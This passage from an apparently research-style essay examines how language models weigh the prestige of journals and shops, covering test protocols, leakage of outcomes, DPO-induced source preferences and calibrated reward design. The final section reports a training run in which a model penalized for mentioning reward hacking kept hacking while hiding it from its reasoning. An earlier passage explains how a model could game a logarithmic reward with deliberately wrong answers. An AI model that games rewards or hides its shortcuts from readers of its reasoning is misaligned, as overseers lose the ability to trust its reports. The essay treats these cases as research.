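4. **Swap the source.** Use venues that could plausibly have published the paper, so that the model doesn't react to an odd combination.
5. **Repeat every version.** Ten runs of each would show how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. In tests of source preference, Schuster and colleagues also control for a model's liking for certain answer labels.
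6. **Estimate the warranted effect.** Group the claims by the confidence the model gave with the source hidden. Within each group, compare how often claims from each source replicated.
7. **Calculate the excess and the Brier scores.** Report them for each field, next to the base rate.
8. **Score the reasons separately.** Record whether the model mentions the source, but judge its trust only by its probabilities, since models often don't mention what influenced them.

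The sixth step accounts for the model's reading skill. Its confidence with the source hidden reflects what it extracted from the paper, so the comparison shows what the source adds for that model. For the 80% reader, the warranted gap between the strong-looking studies from A and B is 10 points.

Comparing the Brier scores from the second and third steps shows whether seeing the source helps. With the journal hidden, the 80% reader can score 0.231. If the reader then sees the journal's name and uses it perfectly, the score improves only slightly, to 0.229. If credentialism instead makes the reader 20 points too confident in every paper from A, the score is 0.249, the same as for someone who hasn't read the papers and always says 52.5%.

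Results by field matter because an average can hide large differences. In the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, swapping labels changed 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms (a component of language models) and 57.8% of those on text summarization. Newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable news outlets.

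### Too few outcomes

Researchers can easily run the label swaps on thousands of papers that nobody has replicated, but measuring the warranted effect requires replication results, which take much more work to get. With 50 strong-looking studies from each journal, an estimated gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so an excess of 20 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 such studies from each journal.

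Comparing Brier scores also requires a large sample. In the last example, the score rises from 0.231 to 0.249. To have an 80% chance of detecting that harm, researchers would need about 750 findings, compared with the 274 claims that SCORE replicated.

Researchers could compare groups of journals instead of single ones, such as those that require authors to share data and those that don't. Until the outcomes become public, they can also reuse them for every model they test. They may not need a precise estimate to catch a badly calibrated model. If the outcomes rule out a warranted gap above 25 points, a model that changes its confidence by 50 points is changing it by at least 25 points too much.

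### When the model already knows the outcome

Many replications are famous, so their results may be in a model's training data. Leaked outcomes usually make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, but in a test of source trust they can also hide credentialism. If the training data included a failed replication, the model may give the original finding a low probability under any journal's name, and so appear to have no excess trust. The same model might still trust a new paper far too much because of where it was published.

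Telling the model to forget later facts doesn't solve the problem of leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model can avoid mentioning those facts in its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them, so the study measures leakage with Brier scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that leakage takes many forms and makes claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

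Web search is another source of leakage, even when researchers filter the results by date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), adding date-filtered search raised Claude's accuracy by 0.3 points and a measure of leakage from 1.0% to 4.7%. For Qwen 3.5, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and leakage rose from 5.2% to 13.1%. Search would also tend to reveal which journal really published the paper being tested, which would undo the label swap, so the basic test should run without it.

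The Center for Open Science avoided the problem in its first round by using unpublished outcomes, as did Chakravorti and colleagues. When that isn't possible, researchers can test for memory directly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives models only a date and asks about an economic outcome they could have learned only from later text, then compares their answers with those of readers that couldn't have learned it. For replications, a researcher could ask a model whether a finding held up, giving it only the paper's title. A model with an earlier training cutoff would be a fairer comparison than chance, because a title alone can make a finding sound implausible.

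### When a replication gets it wrong

A true finding can fail to replicate. Vu and Faridani estimate that when an economics experiment reports a p-value of exactly 0.05, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. If a replication of the same size succeeds, the chance falls to 2%. If it fails, the chance rises only to 21%, because a replication of that size often misses real effects.

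Larger replications help, but less than their planned power suggests. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in SCORE's original studies and 0.10 in its replications. A replication with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so some of SCORE's failed replications probably missed real effects that were smaller than first reported.

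This matters for how researchers word the question. Suppose replications confirm 70% of true findings and 2.5% of false ones. A 10-point gap in replication rates between two journals then reflects a gap of about 15 points in how often their findings are true. If researchers ask the model whether a finding is *true* but judge its answers against replication rates, a calibrated model will appear to overstate the gap between the journals by about 5 points. Asking whether the replication will succeed avoids this.

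The replications themselves can be biased, which better wording can't fix. If journal A publishes more experiments that are hard to repeat than journal B does, A's true findings will fail to replicate more often, and a model that rightly trusts A more will look credentialist.

Devezer and Buzbas make a more basic objection. According to Rubin's summary in *Critical Metascience Roundup*, they argue that an average replication rate across very different studies mixes things that can't be compared and has no stable scientific meaning. This is a serious problem for any single figure meant to describe a journal's reliability, especially if the journal covers several fields. It is less of a problem when comparing similar findings under one fixed criterion, as the sixth step of the protocol requires. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of studies in the sample, so a model that passes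 on psychology experiments could still fail on drug trials.

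## How models could be trained to weigh sources well

A model can learn to favor a source even when every judgment in its training data is fair. Song and colleagues, who measured models' preferences between real websites, also created a preference using fictional shops, then removed a preference for Amazon by changing the training data. Removing a preference suits shopping better than research, where a journal's name may carry information that the text leaves out. For research, it makes more sense to reward a model for giving accurate probabilities on claims that somebody has since tested, but there are few such claims.

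### How fair judgments can create a source preference

Song and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model from comparisons. In their experiment, it worked like this:

1. The model receives a shopping request and two products.
2. The training data mark one choice as better and the other as worse.
3. The training program compares the model's probability for each choice with the probability from a frozen copy, saved before training began.
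4. The program adjusts the model so that the better choice gains more, relative to the copy, than the worse one.
5. It repeats this for thousands of pairs.

In symbols, the program reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better choice − gain of the worse choice))

A choice's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability in the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the copy. The data don't include the reason a choice is better, so the model can learn from anything in the prompt that helps predict the better choice, including the source's name.

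The researchers took 5,000 pairs of real products and replaced the shops' names and addresses with invented sources such as Kelto and Varnis. The better product in each pair met exactly one more of the user's requirements. The versions of the training data differed only in how often the better product came from one of the two sources, called the target. After training, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters chose between products that met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions.

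| Training pairs in which the target source had the better product | How often the models then chose it over an equal product |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 49.4% to 51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |

In the second version, the association was accurate during training. Always picking Kelto would have been right 80% of the time, which would have helped a model that couldn't identify the better product. A model that could read the products well didn't need the name, because the requirements alone determined which product was better. In the test, the products were equally good, so the name was no reason to pick either one.

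Every training pair had contained a better product, so the models could have treated a tie in the test as a difference they had failed to detect. Going by the source would then have been a sensible guess. All the test pairs were ties, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would pass over a better product.

The same thing could happen with research papers. If papers from famous venues answer users' questions well more often than other papers do, answers based on them will usually get higher ratings in the training data, even if the raters never look at the venue.

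DPO can also exaggerate what it teaches. Suppose a model could see only the names, and Kelto had the better product 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ(β × the difference in gains) equals 0.8. With the β of 0.1 that Song and colleagues used, the odds of choosing Kelto would have to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Real training would probably stop well before that point, but it would still push the model toward choosing Kelto every time. Always choosing Kelto is a good policy for someone who has to pick one product and knows only the source, but training a model to do so is a bad way to teach it that Kelto is better 80% of the time.

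### What balanced training removes

Before DPO, the same three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 53.7% to 62.7% of choices between equally suitable products. Song and colleagues then trained them on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, and Amazon's share became 49.7% to 51.9%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, its share fell to 17.7% to 25.3%, so DPO can reverse a preference as well as remove it.

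Balancing could also hide real differences in reliability. In the earlier two-journal example, 60% of journal A's studies replicate and 45% of journal B's do. If a developer pairs random studies from the two journals and keeps the pairs in which exactly one replicates, A's study replicates in 65% of them. Balancing the dataset would change this to 50%, which would teach the model that the journals are equally reliable.

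How much the name should count depends on how well the model judges a study's strength. If the model is right 80% of the time, A's study should win about 61% of these pairs when both studies look strong. If the model is always right, A's study should win half of them, and balancing gives the right answer only in this case.

In this example, ignoring the source lowers the 80% reader's accuracy by only 2.4 points, far less than always favoring the wrong journal would. Balancing is therefore a reasonable default when a model has a strong preference and nobody knows the sources' track records.

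Training on swapped labels would have the same drawback. A developer might show the model each paper under several journals' names and reward it for giving the same answer every time. The model would learn to ignore journals altogether, whatever their records. The method Schuster and colleagues used against repetition avoids this problem because a second copy of the same table never adds evidence.

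### Supplying what the name stands in for

Models sometimes use a shop's name to guess at missing information. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wanted children's clothing for under $50, and neither search result gave a price. The model chose the Walmart result over the eBay one, partly because it expected Walmart's price to be low enough.

To test this explanation, the researchers added the same suitable price to both products. In a separate test, they left the price out and told the model that the shop it usually avoided was the cheap one.

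| Model | Chose the preferred shop | With the same price added | Told the other shop is cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 75.8% |

The missing price explains a good part of the preference in Tulu and Llama 3.1 but very little in Qwen. Search results may also leave out other information, such as quality, which the models could still have been inferring. Stating that the shop had no relation to the price changed the results by at most 1.3 points. Telling a model that the other shop is cheap worked better, but the statement may be false, and someone has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

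For research papers, the model is more likely to be missing information about whether the data are available, whether the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and whether anyone has repeated the study. A developer could reward a model for looking these things up before it relies on the journal's name. In Song and colleagues' web searches, the models couldn't open any pages. Models that can read the full paper may rely less on the source.

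### Teaching a model which sources are reliable

The simplest approach is to ask the model to consider how reliable its sources are, but this may achieve little. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's score on a test of truthful answers rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it first assessed how trustworthy its documents were.

An older approach labels each document by reliability. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) called this credibility-aware generation. It marked documents as high, medium or low in credibility, generated explanations that took the labels into account, and trained models on about 15,000 examples. This can teach a model to use labels, but the labels still have to be accurate. The paper's labels came from a search tool's score for how well each text matched the question, so a false page on the right topic could be labeled highly credible.

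Other researchers have added source labels much earlier, while a model learns from its main body of text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text, then left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. Models learned faster this way, and tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed labels on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without labels on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, because the models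 became worse at using a few words to work out what kind of text they were reading.

Labels like these could help a model keep track of who said what, which it must do before it can learn which sources are usually right. But the training rewards the model only for predicting text, and a tabloid's address helps predict the tabloid's next sentence whether or not that sentence is true. The labels may also make models easier to manipulate, since adding a suitable web address to a prompt, even an invented one, can change how such a model behaves.

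Models can also learn how reliable a source is without anyone labeling it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They trained a model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about the people behind them. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

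The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without answers to check them against. When they later asked the model about the new aliases, it relied more on definitions from the source that had been accurate before. The effect was small, but it was larger in bigger models and when the tag had indicated accuracy more consistently.

This experiment is old, but it suggests how ordinary training could give a model both justified trust and credentialism. In one variation, the usually accurate source was occasionally wrong. When it was accurate often enough, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the other source's true ones, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions. "Accurate" here means only that a source agreed with the rest of the training text. If other documents repeat a famous journal's claims more often, the model may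 learn to treat the journal as reliable for that reason alone.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) showed a model the answers two other AI agents had given in five past rounds, one always right and one always wrong, and tested whether the model used these records to decide which agent to trust. Real sources are rarely so easy to tell apart. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that memory of past interactions changed which agents a model consulted, but detected no gain in the accuracy of its answers. Training a model to pick better sources may therefore be of little use unless the model also learns how much to change its mind after reading them.

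### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a model loses no reward by being certain about everything. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

Damani and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and receives

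reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

Suppose a model with 80% reading accuracy sees a strong-looking study from journal A and predicts that the study will replicate. The true chance that this prediction is right is 70%.

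| Stated confidence | Reward if the study replicates | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model that gives a probability of 90% because it puts too much weight on journal A loses 0.04 on average, the square of its 20-point error. A model that gives 50% because it ignores both the study's apparent strength and the journal loses the same amount. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, all four rows would average 0.70.

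If the training examples show both the source s and the content c, the reward is highest on average when the model states P(claim true | s, c), which is the definition of calibrated source trust. Nobody has to decide beforehand how much weight to give The Lancet's name. As the model gets better at reading papers, the best weight for the journal's name changes without anyone adjusting the reward. This assumes that the training claims resemble those the model will assess later.

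The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a model could exploit this by giving deliberately wrong answers with almost no confidence. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and the reward subtracts the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. The problem disappears if the model only has to forecast whether a finding will replicate, because it gives no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose.

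*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on news questions with known outcomes, using five proper scoring rules. Most of the trained versions did better than the original. The Brier version had the best Brier score and was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, while the logarithmic version had the lowest calibration error. A developer who cares about both ranking and calibration should test more than one rule.

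### Too few resolved claims

News questions are plentiful because events settle them every day. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes training on tens of thousands of them, whereas SCORE replicated 274 claims. The paper also warns that outcomes may already be in a model's training text, in which case training would reward the model for remembering the answer instead of judging the claim.

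With so few outcomes, the reward is noisy. If the right probability is 70% and a model says 80% because of the journal's name, its average reward falls by only 0.01 per claim, while its reward for any one claim differs by 1.6 depending on the outcome. Researchers would need to score this model and a perfectly calibrated one on the same set of about 660 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

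A model could also learn from chance results. If only three of a journal's papers had been retested and none replicated, training might teach the model to distrust that journal. Developers could reduce this risk by replacing journal names with features that many journals share, such as a rule that authors must post their data. They should also test the model on journals it wasn't trained on. *TRACE* (2025) did something similar with a small model that scores the reliability of articles, training it on 80% of the sources and testing it on others. This prevents a model from passing the test by remembering which names had high scores, but the model may still learn those names and use them later.

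Several kinds of training don't need replications. Developers could generate unlimited questions that state how often a source is right, since Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. The two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* had trouble with such questions. Practice could teach a model how to use a source's track record once it knows it, but it wouldn't teach the model the track record of a particular journal, such as The Lancet.

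Developers can also train models on cases where sources conflict. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for following any document is different from teaching it when to reject one. It proposes tests that pair the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, or too little evidence, and that vary the source separately from how persuasively the claim is written. The same mixture would be useful for training, because a model that saw only true updates could earn full reward by accepting every update.

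Another option is to reward good handling of evidence directly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trained a reward model, which scores other models' work, to check whether sources are independent and whether an answer deals properly with conflicts between them. Training on this reward alone raised the average rating of a model's answers from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge. The ratings measure how well the model handled its sources, so they can't replace outcomes. A model could handle every source well and still give The Lancet too much credit. But this kind of training could stop a model from treating forty reviews of one trial as forty pieces of evidence, and it can be done before anyone repeats the trial.

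### Why penalizing talk of prestige could backfire

If a developer penalizes a model for writing sentences like "I chose this paper because it appeared in a top journal," the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the sentence and still choosing the same paper.

Google described a similar problem with shortcuts in training in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, the company accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is a shortcut in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

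During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, and a preference for famous journals is different from cheating on a task. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the model is hiding. If training penalizes a statement but not the behavior behind it, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop making the statement.

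DPO could cause the same problem without an explicit penalty. Suppose human raters compare two answers that recommend the same paper and prefer the one that doesn't mention the journal's fame. Training on that pair would teach the model to leave out the mention of fame, but give it no reason to choose a different paper. An auditor would then have even less evidence of whether the journal's fame influenced the recommendation.

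It would be safer to penalize the effect of the label. A developer could ask for a model's confidence in a claim under two journals' names and apply

penalty = (change in confidence − largest plausible warranted change)²

whenever the change exceeds the largest plausible warranted change. Smaller changes would cost nothing, so the model wouldn't learn to ignore sources. Existing replications could set the limit even if they are too few for a precise estimate of each journal's record. The model's written reasoning should stay out of the calculation, so that it has no incentive to hide the journal's influence. Developers should then repeat the label swap test on claims and journals that the training didn't include, because the model might have learned to give steady answers only for the pairs it practiced on.
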